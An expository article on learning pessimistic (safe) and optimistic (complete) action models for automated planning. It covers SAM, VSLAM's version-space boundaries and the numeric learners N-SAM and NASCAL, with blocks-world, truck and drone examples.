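# Combining pessimistic and optimistic learned planning models

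## Learned action models and the two ways they can be wrong

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that searches for sequences of actions leading from a given situation to a goal. The search program, called a planner, uses an action model, which describes what each action requires and what it changes. People usually write these models by hand, which is slow and error-prone, so since the 1990s researchers have built programs that learn them from observed behaviour.

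An agent that learns an action model from limited data may have seen an action succeed in only one kind of situation, so it cannot tell whether the action would succeed in others. A pessimistic model allows the action only where the data prove that it works, while an optimistic model allows it wherever the data have not ruled it out. An agent can use both, planning with the pessimistic model when it must not fail and using the optimistic model to find actions that might be worth trying. Most research on such pairs assumes that an action always has the same outcome in the same state, and that the agent can observe the whole state.

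### A gripper and some blocks

Take a robot gripper above a table with a few blocks on it. Five kinds of fact describe the scene:

- on(x, y): block x sits directly on block y.
- ontable(x): block x sits on the table.
- clear(x): block x is standing somewhere with nothing on top of it.
- holding(x): the gripper holds block x.
- handempty: the gripper holds nothing.

A literal is one of these facts or its negation, such as "the gripper is not empty". A state specifies whether each fact is true or false. An action has preconditions, which are the literals that must be true before it, and effects, which are the literals it makes true. The gripper's four actions come from *4 Op-blocks world*, a standard version of the puzzle written in PDDL, the language commonly used for planning problems.

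| Action | Preconditions | Facts it makes true | Facts it makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick-up(x) | clear(x), ontable(x), handempty | holding(x) | ontable(x), clear(x), handempty |
| put-down(x) | holding(x) | ontable(x), clear(x), handempty | holding(x) |
| stack(x, y) | holding(x), clear(y) | on(x, y), clear(x), handempty | holding(x), clear(y) |
| unstack(x, y) | on(x, y), clear(x), handempty | holding(x), clear(y) | on(x, y), clear(x), handempty |

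Each row is an action schema, a template with parameters x and y. Replacing the parameters with particular blocks gives a concrete instance, such as stack(A, B), which the gripper executes.

An action a works in a state s if s contains all of a's preconditions (pre(a) ⊆ s). The resulting state s′ contains the effects of a and everything in s that those effects do not contradict. The triple (s, a, s′) is a transition. A plan is a sequence of actions in which each action works in the state left by the previous one, and the last action leads to a state where the goal holds. If A, B and C are all on the table and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C, one plan is pick-up(B), stack(B, C), pick-up(A), stack(A, B).

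The table gives the true model, the one the environment follows. The learning agent starts with the names of the actions and facts and has to work out the preconditions and effects.

### What a success and a failure reveal

Some learners work offline from traces, which are records of earlier plans, possibly carried out by a human, that give the state before and after every action. Others work online, by acting and observing what happens. *Online Learning of Action Models for PDDL Planning* (Lamanna, Saetti and colleagues, 2021) points out that offline learners may have no traces for a new environment, and that existing traces may never visit the situations needed to determine what an action requires. Online learners will attempt some actions that fail. *Online Learning of Numeric Action Models for Planning* (Mordoch, Benyamin and colleagues, 2026) makes the convenient assumption that the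 agent notices the failure and the state stays the same.

Suppose the agent has a single trace. A, B and C stand on the table, and the gripper picks up A and stacks it on B. Juba, Le and Stern (2021), in *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models*, give three rules for reading a success of this kind:

- A literal that was false before the action cannot be a precondition.
- A literal that is false after the action cannot be an effect.
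- A literal that was false before and is true after must be an effect.

For stack(x, y), eleven facts can describe the two blocks and the gripper, which makes 22 candidate literals with their negations. One success removes half of them. Eight of the remaining eleven are negations that always hold when the gripper is holding x (x is not on the table, for instance), so they do no harm. The other three are holding(x), clear(y) and ontable(y). The true model requires only the first two of these, and ontable(y) remains because B happened to be on the table during that success.

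More traces of the same sort would not expose the coincidence. *Neurosymbolic Action Model Learning under Partial Observability* notes that if a fact is true before every recorded use of an action and stays true afterwards, the traces fit equally well whether the fact is required or irrelevant. The only way to find out is to try the action when the fact is false. If the action succeeds, the fact is not required. If it fails and every other candidate precondition was true, the fact is required.

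A successful action can rule out many candidate preconditions at once, but a failed one is harder to interpret. Suppose the gripper holds A and tries to put it on B, but B now has C on top of it and D beneath it. The attempt fails. Two of the remaining candidates, clear(B) and ontable(B), were false in that state, so the agent can conclude only that at least one of them is a real precondition. It learns nothing about effects, since nothing changed. A failure identifies a specific precondition only when exactly one remaining candidate was false.

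### Allowing too much and forbidding too much

A learned model can allow an impossible transition or forbid a possible one. *Autonomous Learning of Action Models for Planning* (Mehta, Tadepalli and Fern, 2011) calls these inclusion and exclusion mistakes.

In the gripper's world, a model has the first kind of error if it gives stack the correct effects but no preconditions. A planner using this model can propose building the three-block tower with stack(B, C) and then stack(A, B), without picking anything up. The plan fails at the first step because the gripper is empty. A model has the opposite error if it gives stack its two true preconditions plus a third, that y must be on the table. Every stacking this model allows will work, but it rules out adding a block to the top of a tower, which the gripper can do. A model that predicts the wrong effects has both kinds of error, because it includes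 an impossible transition and omits the one that really happens.

Aineto and Scala (2024), in *Action Model Learning with Guarantees*, make this exact by treating a model M as the set T(M) of all the transitions it allows. Writing M* for the true model:

- M is safe (Aineto and Scala say "sound") if T(M) ⊆ T(M*).
- M is complete if T(M) ⊇ T(M*).

Every plan that a safe model yields will work in the real environment. A complete model allows every plan that works there, and possibly some that do not, so if it contains no plan for a task, the task has no solution. An optimistic model tends to allow untested actions but may still leave out some true transitions, so it is not necessarily complete.

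Safety and completeness are each easy to achieve alone, since a model that forbids every action is safe and one in which any action can lead anywhere is complete. The useful models are the safe one that allows as much as possible and the complete one that allows as little as possible. Aineto and Scala obtain both from the boundaries of the version space, which is the set of all models in the assumed class that agree with every observation so far.

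A model's precision is the share of the transitions it allows that are real, and its recall is the share of real transitions that it allows. With three blocks, the gripper can reach 22 states, and the true model allows 12 stack transitions across them. The version of stack that requires the target block to be on the table allows six of these and no others, so its precision is 1 and its recall is one half. The version without preconditions allows 132 transitions, including all 12 real ones, so its recall is 1 and its precision is one in eleven. *Differentiable Learning of Lifted Action Schemas for Classical Planning* notes that a planner may return invalid plans if the model's precision is below 1, and may miss plans that exist if its recall is below 1.

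A model can omit many transitions without preventing the agent from reaching its goals. Mehta and colleagues call a model adequate if it is safe and contains a plan for every solvable goal of the kind the agent will face. Their example is a city driver who could reach every place of interest using a map that shows only one route between any two of them.

### The Safe Action Model rule

The idea of learning a deliberately safe model from traces comes from Stern and Juba's *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models* (2017). They had in mind settings where a failed plan is unacceptable or the agent cannot replan, such as a team of tiny robots delivering a drug inside a patient's body. Such an agent cannot experiment, so it must learn from successful traces supplied by someone else.

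Juba and colleagues extended the method from concrete instances to action schemas, so that what the agent sees happen to A and B also applies to C and D. Their algorithm, Safe Action Model (SAM) learning, handles each action as follows:

1. Begin by assuming that the action requires every literal and changes nothing.
2. For each recorded success, strike from the preconditions every literal that was false beforehand.
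3. For each recorded success, add to the effects every literal that was false before and true afterwards.

The learned preconditions are therefore all the literals that held in every successful use of the action, and the learned effects are all the observed changes. The model omits any action that appears in no trace.

The learned preconditions can err only by being too strict, because a true precondition held in every success and step 2 therefore never removes it. SAM can miss an effect that the traces never showed, but the unneeded preconditions it keeps prevent the missed effect from making a prediction wrong. Suppose that stacking also switched on a lamp, and that the lamp was already on in every trace. SAM would miss this effect, but it would keep "the lamp is on" as a precondition, because that held before every success. The learned model would then allow stacking only when the lamp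 is already on, where switching it on makes no difference.

The argument assumes that actions are deterministic, that states are fully observed, and that each precondition is a list of literals that must all hold. The basic version for schemas also assumes that the traces never fill two parameters of an action with the same object. Under these assumptions, Juba and colleagues prove that the learned model is safe. For the version that learns concrete instances, they also show that no other safe model consistent with the same traces is more permissive, and they report that this property carries over to schemas. SAM's caution therefore reflects the limits of what can be proved from the traces, and no algorithm could loosen the model without giving up the safety guarantee or assuming more about the environment.

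### A tower the safe model cannot build

When the rule is applied to the single trace in which the gripper picked up A and stacked it on B, SAM finds the three true preconditions of pick-up, two harmless negated preconditions and all the correct effects. For stack, it also finds all the correct effects but keeps ontable(y) as a precondition. This gives the overly strict version of stack, which has a recall of one half.

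The agent's next task is to build a tower with A on B and B on C, starting with all three blocks on the table. The safe model allows pick-up(B), then stack(B, C), because C is on the table, then pick-up(A). It forbids the last step, stack(A, B), because B is now on C. No other sequence avoids this problem, since the gripper cannot lift B with A on top, so B must already be on C when A is stacked. Traces of put-down and unstack would add those actions to the model, but the model still would not allow the tower. The planner therefore reports that the task has no solution, even though these four steps would solve it.

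One more trace would fix this if it showed a block being placed on a block that was not on the table. Stern and Juba give a similar example with a delivery truck. After one trace, the model lets the truck drive between two places only when the package is in a particular location, and a second trace with the package elsewhere removes the requirement. Juba and colleagues also bound the number of traces SAM needs before unsolved tasks become rare. In their tests on twelve standard planning domains, SAM recovered the true model from at most two traces each time.

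Results were more mixed in a later benchmark, *Evaluating Planning Model-Learning Algorithms* (2025). Stern, Lamanna and colleagues gave SAM and three other learners ten traces in each of 20 domains, then tested them on new problems. SAM's precision in predicting when an action would work was 1.00 in every domain, and none of its plans failed. Its coverage, the share of solvable tasks for which the agent finds a working plan with its learned model, varied widely. SAM solved every test problem in 13 domains, including the blocks world, but only 20% in a planetary rover domain, 10% in an elevator domain, and none in two transport domains, nomystery and tpp. Stern and colleagues attributed the low coverage mainly to unnecessary negative preconditions, which require some fact to be false. Recall did not predict coverage well, since it was 0.87 in the elevator domain and only 0.77 in a satellite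 domain where SAM solved every problem. Coverage seems to depend on whether the tasks need the transitions that the model forbids.

An agent can increase its coverage by making an extra assumption. OffLAM, another learner in the comparison, assumes that actions have no negative preconditions. This is true in all 20 domains, and OffLAM solved every problem in the two domains where SAM solved none. In a gold-mining domain, however, all of OffLAM's plans failed because the traces never showed an action making a particular fact false. SAM had not seen that effect either, but it had kept the fact's absence as a precondition, as with the lamp, and all of its plans worked.

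An agent with only a safe model cannot distinguish an impossible task from one that its traces have not yet shown to be possible. For the gripper, a single successful stacking would supply the missing evidence, but the safe model forbids that action. Mehta and colleagues note that an agent that learns only by carrying out its own plans cannot recover from exclusion mistakes. What should the agent do when its safe model yields no plan and nobody will supply another trace?

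## Computing a pessimistic and an optimistic model from the same data

SAM learns only from successes, but VSLAM, which Aineto and Scala published in 2024, also learns from failures. This can help an agent find out whether a task is impossible when its safe model yields no plan. VSLAM keeps track of all the action models that agree with the observations so far, and the agent can derive both a safe model and a complete model from them.

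### Keeping every hypothesis that fits

VSLAM adapts an older method of learning general rules from examples. *Version Spaces* (Mitchell, 1977) described the method using Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules in chemical spectroscopy. The learner keeps every rule that fits the examples so far, rather than choosing one rule and revising it whenever an example contradicts it. When a new example arrives, the learner deletes the rules that conflict with it, and the remaining rules form the version space.

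A textbook chapter, *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering*, uses the example of Aldo, who enjoys a water sport on some days. Six attributes describe each day, including the sky, the air temperature and the wind. A hypothesis requires particular values for some attributes and accepts any value for the rest, which gives 973 different hypotheses. The records cover four days, all with a strong wind. Aldo enjoyed the sport on the three sunny, warm days but not on the rainy, cold one.

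The strictest hypothesis that fits is "sunny, warm and windy", since any further requirement would exclude one of the good days. The loosest are "sunny" and "warm", since dropping the only requirement from either would include the bad day. The other hypotheses that fit, such as "sunny and windy", lie between these extremes. Six of the 973 hypotheses fit, and the learner can represent all six by storing the strictest one and the two loosest. Mitchell calls the strictest hypotheses the specific boundary and the loosest ones the general boundary. Aineto and Scala call them the lower and upper boundaries.

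### Four boundaries for each action

VSLAM keeps one version space for an action's preconditions and another for its effects. It can treat them separately because combining any precondition list that fits the data with any effect list that fits the data gives an action model that also fits.

In the table, s is the state before the action, s′ is the state after it, and s′ \ s is the set of literals that became true.

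| Boundary | Starting value | After a success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower preconditions: one list P | Every literal | Keep only the literals of P that are in s | Discard P if s satisfies all of it |
| Upper preconditions: alternative lists Q | Only the empty list | Discard each Q that s does not satisfy | Replace each Q that s satisfies with the lists Q ∪ {l}, one for each literal l in P \ s |
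| Lower effects: one list E | The empty list | Add s′ \ s to E, but discard E if it contains a literal that is false in s′ | No change |
| Upper effects: one list F | Every literal | Keep only the literals of F that are in s′, but discard F if it lacks any of s′ \ s | No change |

The lower preconditions initially require every fact and its negation, which no state can satisfy, so the pessimistic model starts by forbidding the action. The upper preconditions initially require nothing. The lower effects list contains what the action certainly makes true, and the upper effects list contains everything it might make true.

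After a success, VSLAM updates the lower preconditions with the SAM rule, which removes any literal that was false beforehand, since it cannot be a precondition. For the same reason, VSLAM discards any upper alternative that requires such a literal.

When an action fails, at least one of its real preconditions must have been false, so any upper alternative that the state satisfied was too permissive. VSLAM replaces each such alternative with several stricter ones, each of which adds one literal that might explain the failure. The added literal must have been false in that state and must still be in the lower list, because earlier successes have ruled out literals no longer in the list as preconditions.

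If the observations are correct, a failure never changes the lower preconditions. That list always contains every real precondition, and one of those was false, so the pessimistic model already excluded the attempt. SAM can therefore ignore failures if the agent only needs a safe model.

The effect rules follow from the condition that an effect list e agrees with a success exactly when s′ \ s ⊆ e ⊆ s′. The list must therefore include every literal that became true and no literal that was false afterwards. Literals that were true both before and after remain undecided, since the action may or may not set them.

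In the gripper's world, stack(x, y) has 22 candidate literals, so there are about 4.2 million possible precondition lists. After the agent's single success, with B on the table, the lower list has 11 literals and the upper boundary is the empty list, so 2,048 precondition lists remain possible. The five literals that became true must be effects, and the six others that were true before and after may be, which leaves 64 possible effect lists.

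Suppose the agent then makes the failed attempt described earlier, in which clear(y) and ontable(y) were both false. The upper boundary changes from the empty list to two alternatives, {clear(y)} and {ontable(y)}, and 1,536 precondition lists still fit the data.

### The same observations in either order

Aineto and Scala illustrate the rules with a single action and two facts, here called p and q. The action requires p and makes it false, while q is irrelevant. The agent has already seen the action succeed once, with p true and q false. Two more observations follow:

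- The action succeeds when p and q are both true. Afterwards p is false and q is still true.
- The action fails when p is false and q is true.

| What the agent has seen | Lower preconditions | Upper preconditions | States where the safe model allows the action | States where the complete model allows the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The earlier success | {p, not q} | { } | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Plus the new success only | {p} | { } | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
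| Plus the failure only | {p, not q} | {p} or {not q} | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Plus both | {p} | {p} | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

If the success comes first, it removes "not q" from the lower list, because the action worked while q was true. Only the literal p can then explain the failure that follows, so the upper boundary moves directly from the empty list to {p}.

If the failure comes first, either "p" or "not q" could have caused it, since both were false. The upper boundary splits into two alternatives, {p} and {not q}, and the complete model forbids the action only in the state where it failed. The later success removes "not q" from the lower list and eliminates the alternative {not q}.

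Both orders leave p as the only possible precondition. A failure that was ambiguous when it happened can therefore become informative later. The agent does not need to store the failure, because the split boundary preserves what it implied.

The agent needs only the new success to update the action's effects. The earlier success showed that the action makes p false, but q was false before and after, so the action might also have set q to false. Since q stayed true in the new success, the agent can rule that out.

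### Building the two models

To build the safe model, VSLAM gives each action its lower preconditions and lower effects. The result is the same model that SAM learns.

The complete model needs a richer format than an ordinary action, which has one list of preconditions and one list of effects. After the failed attempt to stack A on B, the agent knows that the target must be clear or on the table, but a single list of required literals cannot express "or". Requiring both would exclude cases that may be possible, and an empty list would allow the attempt that just failed. The complete model therefore keeps all the upper alternatives and allows the action wherever at least one holds.

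The data also leave the effects of stack uncertain. Block B was on the table before and after the only successful stacking, so the data are consistent with an odd version of stack that always makes the lower block end up on the table. If the gripper stacks A on B while B is on C, B might be only on C afterward, or it might be both on C and on the table. The complete model has to include both outcomes, and every other outcome produced by an effect list consistent with the data.

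The safe model avoids this problem because an undecided effect is also in the lower preconditions, so it is already true wherever the model allows the action. SAM could safely miss the lamp for the same reason.

A plan counts in the complete model if at least one choice of possible outcomes would reach the goal, because the model is meant to avoid overlooking a plan that might work. Most planning with uncertain outcomes instead requires a plan to work whichever outcome occurs. In the complete model, a plan can even rely on outcomes at different steps that no single consistent model would produce together.

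The complete model is most optimistic about an action that the agent has never seen succeed. The action's upper effects still contain every literal, so it could make exactly the goal true. If the action has never failed either, the complete model allows it in every state, and any goal seems reachable in one step.

Action schemas limit this a little, because an action can change only facts about the objects that fill its parameters. If the gripper has never tried unstack, the complete model still allows unstack(B, C) to put B on C and unstack(A, B) to put A on B. The model therefore allows a two-step plan for building the three-block tower, although unstack actually takes one block off another.

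### What each model guarantees

The safe model allows exactly the transitions that all consistent models share, and the complete model allows every transition that appears in at least one of them. Aineto and Scala (2026), in *Learning Numeric Action Models with Anytime Guarantees*, write this as an intersection and a union. If D is the set of observations and M_D the set of models that agree with it, then:

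- T(safe) = the intersection of T(M) over all M in M_D.
- T(complete) = the union of T(M) over all M in M_D.

The true model M* is one of the models in M_D, provided that the observations are correct and the assumed class of models contains it. It follows that T(safe) ⊆ T(M*) ⊆ T(complete). A plan is a chain of transitions, so the same relation holds for plans. For any starting state and goal, with Π standing for the set of plans that reach the goal:

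Π(safe) ⊆ Π(M*) ⊆ Π(complete)

These guarantees hold after any number of observations, including none, although at that point the safe model allows nothing and the complete model allows everything.

Aineto and Scala also prove that the safe model cannot allow more transitions, nor the complete model fewer, without losing its guarantee. If a transition is added to the safe model, at least one consistent model forbids it, and that model might be the true one. Likewise, the true model might allow any transition removed from the complete model, because at least one consistent model does.

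### Three possible verdicts

With both models, the agent can sort any task into one of three classes:

- **A safe plan exists.** The safe model contains a plan, and the plan will work.
- **The task is impossible.** The complete model contains no plan, so the true model contains none either.
- **The answer is unknown.** The complete model contains a plan but the safe model does not.

The remaining case, in which the safe model has a plan and the complete model has none, cannot occur because every plan in the safe model is also in the complete model.

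The example with p and q shows how one observation can move tasks between these classes. Suppose the agent has seen only the earlier success, p and q are now both true, and no other action is available. The agent can't tell whether it can make p false, because the action has never succeeded while q was true. It also can't tell whether it can make q false, because the action might have that effect. The new success gives the agent a safe plan for making p false. It also shows that the action never changes q, so making q false is impossible.

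The three-block tower remains in the unknown class even after the failed attempt to stack A on B. In the correct plan, B is clear when the gripper puts A on it, and {clear(y)} is one of the two upper alternatives. The complete model therefore allows the plan, while the safe model still forbids its last step because B is not on the table.

The two models also bound the length of the true shortest plan, which is at least as long as the shortest plan in the complete model and at most as long as the shortest plan in the safe model. If these two bounds are equal, the agent knows that its shortest safe plan is as short as possible, even without knowing the true model.

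A verdict of "impossible" can be hard to reach because the planner has to search the complete model exhaustively, and that model can be very large. For example, if an action fails three times and each failure has two possible explanations, none of them shared, the action has eight alternative precondition lists. If it also has 64 possible effect lists, a planner that can handle only ordinary actions would need 512 versions of it.

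The 2026 software package *ASCAL*, by Diego Aineto, Enrico Scala and Pablo Copete, offers a compact optimistic model as well as the full complete one. The compact model has one version of the action for each alternative precondition list, which makes planning fast. It is not complete, so failing to find a plan in it does not prove the task is impossible. It is more useful for suggesting a plan to try.

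### A test on four planning domains

Aineto and Scala tested both models on blocks world, Miconic (elevators), a satellite domain and Driverlog (deliveries). They generated 20 random problems in each domain and solved them with an ordinary planner. They used the steps of the plans as examples of successful actions. For examples of failed actions, they randomly picked actions that did not work in the states the plans passed through.

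The original domains were too easy, since two problems supplied nearly all the distinct successes available. Aineto and Scala therefore gave the actions extra parameters, which multiplied the number of distinct successes by 10 to 30. They used half the observations for learning and half for testing, and varied the number of failures per success in the learning data.

They scored each model by its F1, which combines precision and recall:

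F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The safe model always has a precision of 1, so its F1 depends on its recall. The complete model always has a recall of 1, so its F1 depends on its precision.

| Domain | Successes collected | Failures collected | Failures per success during learning | F1 of a model that allows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 66 | 882 | 1, 5 or 10 | 0.13 |
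| Driverlog | 169 | 903 | 1, 3 or 5 | 0.27 |
| Miconic | 138 | 381 | 1, 2 or 3 | 0.42 |
| Satellite | 64 | 166 | 1, 2 or 3 | 0.44 |

The complete model generally scored higher at first, and the safe model overtook it as observations accumulated. The safe model did relatively well in the blocks world, where failures greatly outnumbered successes, while the complete model did better in Miconic and the satellite domain, where the two counts were closer. Aineto and Scala explain that a large share of failures tends to accompany strict preconditions, and that a strict true model is closer to the pessimistic extreme.

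The scoring method explains part of this pattern. With no data, the safe model allows nothing and scores zero, while the complete model allows everything. The last column of the table gives the score that a model allowing everything would earn if the test half had the same mix as the whole collection. The complete model therefore starts ahead before any learning, by much more in the satellite domain than in the blocks world.

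The experiment also included FAMA, an older learner that returns a single model consistent with the data but doesn't guarantee that the model is safe or complete. FAMA did best in the blocks world, where its assumption that actions have no negative preconditions left the true model as the only candidate after a few observations. In Miconic, its score rose and fell as data arrived, while the safe and complete models only improved. FAMA ran out of memory in the other two domains.

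Aineto and Scala conclude that both models are worth learning, since each is stronger under different conditions. The F1 scores support this only indirectly, because they measure how well a model classifies individual transitions. The experiment did not count how many tasks an agent could solve or correctly identify as impossible. As the results for SAM showed, a model with high recall can still miss the transitions needed to solve a task.

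### When the boundaries meet or disappear

A version space converges when its lower and upper boundaries contain the same single hypothesis. Under the assumptions above, that hypothesis must be correct, so the agent knows it has nothing left to learn about those preconditions or effects. SAM cannot detect convergence because it keeps only the lower boundary and has no record of how many looser hypotheses still fit the data.

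The lower and upper boundaries may never meet, even though the safe and complete models can still come to agree on every state the gripper can reach. For example, the agent can never observe a successful stacking that starts with an empty gripper, so "the gripper is not empty" will always stay in stack's lower preconditions. A failed attempt with an empty gripper cannot show that this literal is required, because holding(x) is false then too. The upper boundary therefore always keeps an alternative without the literal. An agent that waited for the boundaries to meet would keep looking for a difference it could never observe.

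A version space collapses when no hypothesis fits all the observations. In VSLAM, this happens when an update discards the last hypothesis in a boundary. The version space can collapse because the true model lies outside the assumed class. *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration* (2026) uses a test domain in which moving a briefcase also moves everything inside it. If the briefcase goes from home to the office with a pencil inside, VSLAM records "the pencil is at the office" as a certain effect. If the briefcase later makes the same trip while the pencil stays at home, that literal is false afterwards. No fixed list of effects can explain both trips, so the version space for the effects is empty.

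The other cause is an incorrect observation. *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering* reports that noisy data greatly limit the practical use of version spaces, because a single conflicting example permanently eliminates a hypothesis. Aineto and Scala assume no noise and leave handling it to future work.

Collapse of the version space reveals that something is wrong, but it can come only after a failure that the safe model was meant to prevent. Suppose a camera error makes the agent record a successful stacking on a block that was not clear. VSLAM then removes clear(y) from the lower preconditions, so the supposedly safe model allows the gripper to stack blocks on covered ones. The version space collapses only when the agent relies on this model and fails.

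An error in the other direction may produce no warning. Suppose the agent has learned everything about its four actions except whether stack requires the lower block to be on the table. It tries to put A on B while B is on C, the gripper slips, and the agent records a failure. Only ontable(y) could explain the failure, so VSLAM adds it to the upper preconditions. The complete model then contains no plan for the three-block tower, and the agent concludes that the task is impossible. Neither model now allows the one action that would expose the mistake, so an agent that trusts them will never try it again.

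## Bounds on numeric preconditions and effects

Many actions depend on quantities as well as facts. Suppose a truck burns one unit of fuel per kilometre. It can drive to its next stop only if fuel − distance ≥ 0, and the trip changes its fuel to fuel − distance. There are infinitely many possible conditions of this kind, so a learner cannot list them all and eliminate the wrong ones. It can still compute a pessimistic and an optimistic bound by treating each state as a point in a space with one dimension per quantity.

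The learners described here assume that an action's numeric preconditions are linear inequalities that must all hold, and that its effects are linear functions of the quantities. The states that satisfy these inequalities form a convex region, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.

### The convex hull of past successes

Suppose the truck has completed three trips: 10 km with 40 units of fuel, 50 km with 60 units, and 20 km with 90 units. On a chart of fuel against distance, these trips are the corners of a triangle. The region that satisfies the true preconditions is convex and contains all three corners, so it must contain the whole triangle. The truck can therefore safely attempt 25 km with 60 units, even though it has never tried that trip.

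With more successes, the triangle becomes their convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains them all. *Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models* (Mordoch, Shperberg and colleagues, 2023) uses this hull as the safe precondition for quantities. Its algorithm, N-SAM, handles facts with the SAM rule.

N-SAM leaves an action out of its model until the action's successes span every dimension, which requires at least n + 1 successes for n quantities. An improved version, N-SAM*, can include the action after fewer. After the first two trips, it allows the truck to drive when its fuel and distance lie on the line segment between those two trips, such as 30 km with 50 units. In Zenotravel, an air travel domain, N-SAM* solved 75% of the test problems after a few traces, while N-SAM solved none.

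The hull can be far too strict. The hull of the three trips excludes driving 10 km with 100 units of fuel, because no success used more than 90. *Learning Numeric Planning Domain Models From Positive Observations* (Watted, Mordoch and Stern, 2026) describes a worst case for this type of condition, x ≥ y. If all the successes lie on a circle inside the permitted region, the hull of any number of them excludes every other point on the circle, so an agent could observe a thousand successes and still be unable to prove that a new state on the circle is safe.

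Hulls can also produce so many numeric inequalities that planning becomes slow. After 50 traces in a satellite domain, N-SAM's model contained about 3,300 on average.

The safety guarantee also assumes exact arithmetic. In a Minecraft domain, Watted and colleagues found that N-SAM produced failing plans for 13% of the test problems, about as many as it solved. The plans failed because small rounding errors accumulated from step to step. Mordoch and colleagues show that the guarantee can be restored if every observed success lies at least ℓε inside the true boundary, where ε is the largest error a step can add and ℓ is the maximum plan length. Even then, the guarantee does not cover goals that involve quantities.

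### Why failures cannot enlarge the hull

It might seem that failures could help the agent extend its safe region by revealing where the true boundary lies. In their later work on NOAM, an online learner that keeps both a safe and an optimistic model, Mordoch and colleagues prove that this is impossible. The argument has four steps:

1. The true region is convex, contains every success and contains no failure.
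2. It therefore contains the whole hull of the successes, so the hull contains no failure either.
3. A finite list of linear inequalities can describe the hull, so the hull itself might be the true region. It fits every success and every failure.
4. A safe precondition may allow only states that every consistent precondition allows. It therefore cannot extend beyond the hull.

Failures can only tighten the optimistic bound. The same was true for facts, where failures never changed the lower preconditions.

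The theorem depends on letting the true precondition contain any number of inequalities. If the agent has stronger prior knowledge, failures can enlarge the safe region. Suppose the agent knew there was exactly one limit on fuel, but not whether it was a minimum or a maximum. A success with 50 units would prove only that 50 units is safe. A failure with 30 units would then show that the limit is a minimum, so every amount above 50 would also be safe.

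### Known directions and unknown limits

NASCAL, which Aineto and Scala published in 2026, extends their version-space method to quantities. It computes both a safe model and a complete model, but it must be given the orientation of each possible inequality in advance. For the truck, this means specifying that the relevant quantity is fuel − distance, but not how large the difference must be.

This knowledge makes the safe model much less strict. The smallest difference among the three successful trips was 10, so NASCAL's safe model allows any trip with fuel − distance ≥ 10, including driving 10 km with 100 units, which was not allowed under the hull. If the truck then fails to drive 25 km with 20 units, a difference of −5, the complete model requires the difference to be greater than −5. Only differences between −5 and 10 remain uncertain.

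In general, NASCAL writes a numeric precondition as

Wx + b ≥ 0

where x lists the quantities, each row of W gives one known orientation, and b contains the unknown limits. A region of this form is a polytope, the counterpart of a polygon in any number of dimensions. NASCAL keeps one inner polytope, which contains only states that certainly work, and one or more outer polytopes, which together contain every state that might work. It updates them as follows:

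- **After a success**, it loosens the limits of the inner polytope just enough to include the new state. It discards any outer polytope that excludes the state.
- **After a failure**, it replaces each outer polytope that includes the state with several smaller ones, each of which tightens one limit just enough to exclude it. It keeps only the largest ones that still contain every success.

Aineto and Scala illustrate these rules with a box. Suppose a drone can photograph a target only from within 10 metres of it along both the x-axis and the y-axis. The agent knows that x and y each have a lower and an upper limit, but doesn't know their values.

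| Observation | Inner polytope | Outer polytopes |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | No state | Every state |
| Success at (2, 3) | Only (2, 3) | Every state |
| Failure at (14, 6) | Only (2, 3) | x < 14, or y < 6 |
| Success at (−5, 8) | −5 ≤ x ≤ 2 and 3 ≤ y ≤ 8 | x < 14 |
| Failure at (0, −12) | −5 ≤ x ≤ 2 and 3 ≤ y ≤ 8 | x < 14 and y > −12 |

The first failure has two possible explanations, since both x and y were larger than in the only success so far. The next success has y = 8, so y = 6 cannot have caused the failure, and x must have been too large. The second failure has only one explanation, because the agent already knows that x = 0 is acceptable.

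The guarantees fail if W does not contain the true orientation. For example, if the truck's agent considered only separate limits on fuel and distance, the three successes would give it a box from 40 to 90 units of fuel and from 10 to 50 km. Its "safe" model would then allow a 50 km trip with 40 units of fuel, and the truck would run out of fuel 10 km short.

An agent that is unsure of the orientations can include many candidates in W. Adding candidates makes the inner polytope stricter, but it remains safe. If W contains every possible orientation, the polytope shrinks to the convex hull. The choice of W therefore determines how much the agent gains over N-SAM and how much it relies on prior knowledge.

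### Effects as solutions of equations

NASCAL learns numeric effects by solving equations. For the truck, the new amount of fuel is w₁ × fuel + w₂ × distance + c, with three unknown numbers. Each successful trip supplies one equation:

- 40w₁ + 10w₂ + c = 30
- 60w₁ + 50w₂ + c = 10
- 90w₁ + 20w₂ + c = 70

The only solution is w₁ = 1, w₂ = −1 and c = 0, so the new amount is fuel − distance. Failures don't add any equations.

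With too few successes, many effects fit. Suppose an action has changed a single quantity x from 1 to 3, and its effect has the form x := wx + c. The observation shows only that w + c = 3, which is a line of possible pairs (w, c). Aineto and Scala describe the whole line with one free number λ:

x := (3 − λ)x + λ

The action might triple x (λ = 0), add 2 to it (λ = 2) or set it to 3 (λ = 3). All three effects give 3 when x is 1, but they give 6, 4 and 3 when x is 2.

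NASCAL's safe model disables the action until only one effect remains. Aineto and Scala reason that the consistent models share no transition while several effects are possible. But every consistent model must include the observed transition from 1 to 3, so the action is safe when x is 1, and NASCAL's safe model is stricter than necessary here. N-SAM* avoids the problem by requiring x = 1 and using any effect that fits, since they all give the same result there. SAM handled the lamp in the same way.

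The complete model has to keep the entire line of effects, so it makes λ an extra variable that the planner can adjust before each use of the action. When x is 1, the result is always 3. When x is 2, the result is 6 − λ, so the planner can reach any value by choosing λ. As with facts, it can choose a different λ at each step.

One more successful execution from a different starting value would determine the effect. If the action changed x from 2 to 4, only adding 2 would be consistent with both observations. An agent that already knows the action adds a constant needs only the first observation.

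### How quickly the two bounds tighten

Aineto and Scala tested NASCAL in six domains: counters, a variant called fo-counters, block-grouping, rover, sailing and a new domain called shapes. They took successes from plans and failures from random walks, and started each learner with one success per action. NASCAL received the correct orientations and N-SAM did not, so the comparison measures the value of that extra knowledge.

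The recall of NASCAL's safe model rose at least as fast as N-SAM's. Their recall was similar in counters and block-grouping, but NASCAL's was much higher in sailing and shapes, where the numeric preconditions are more complex. The complete model's precision improved steadily in all six domains, though sailing and shapes were again the hardest.

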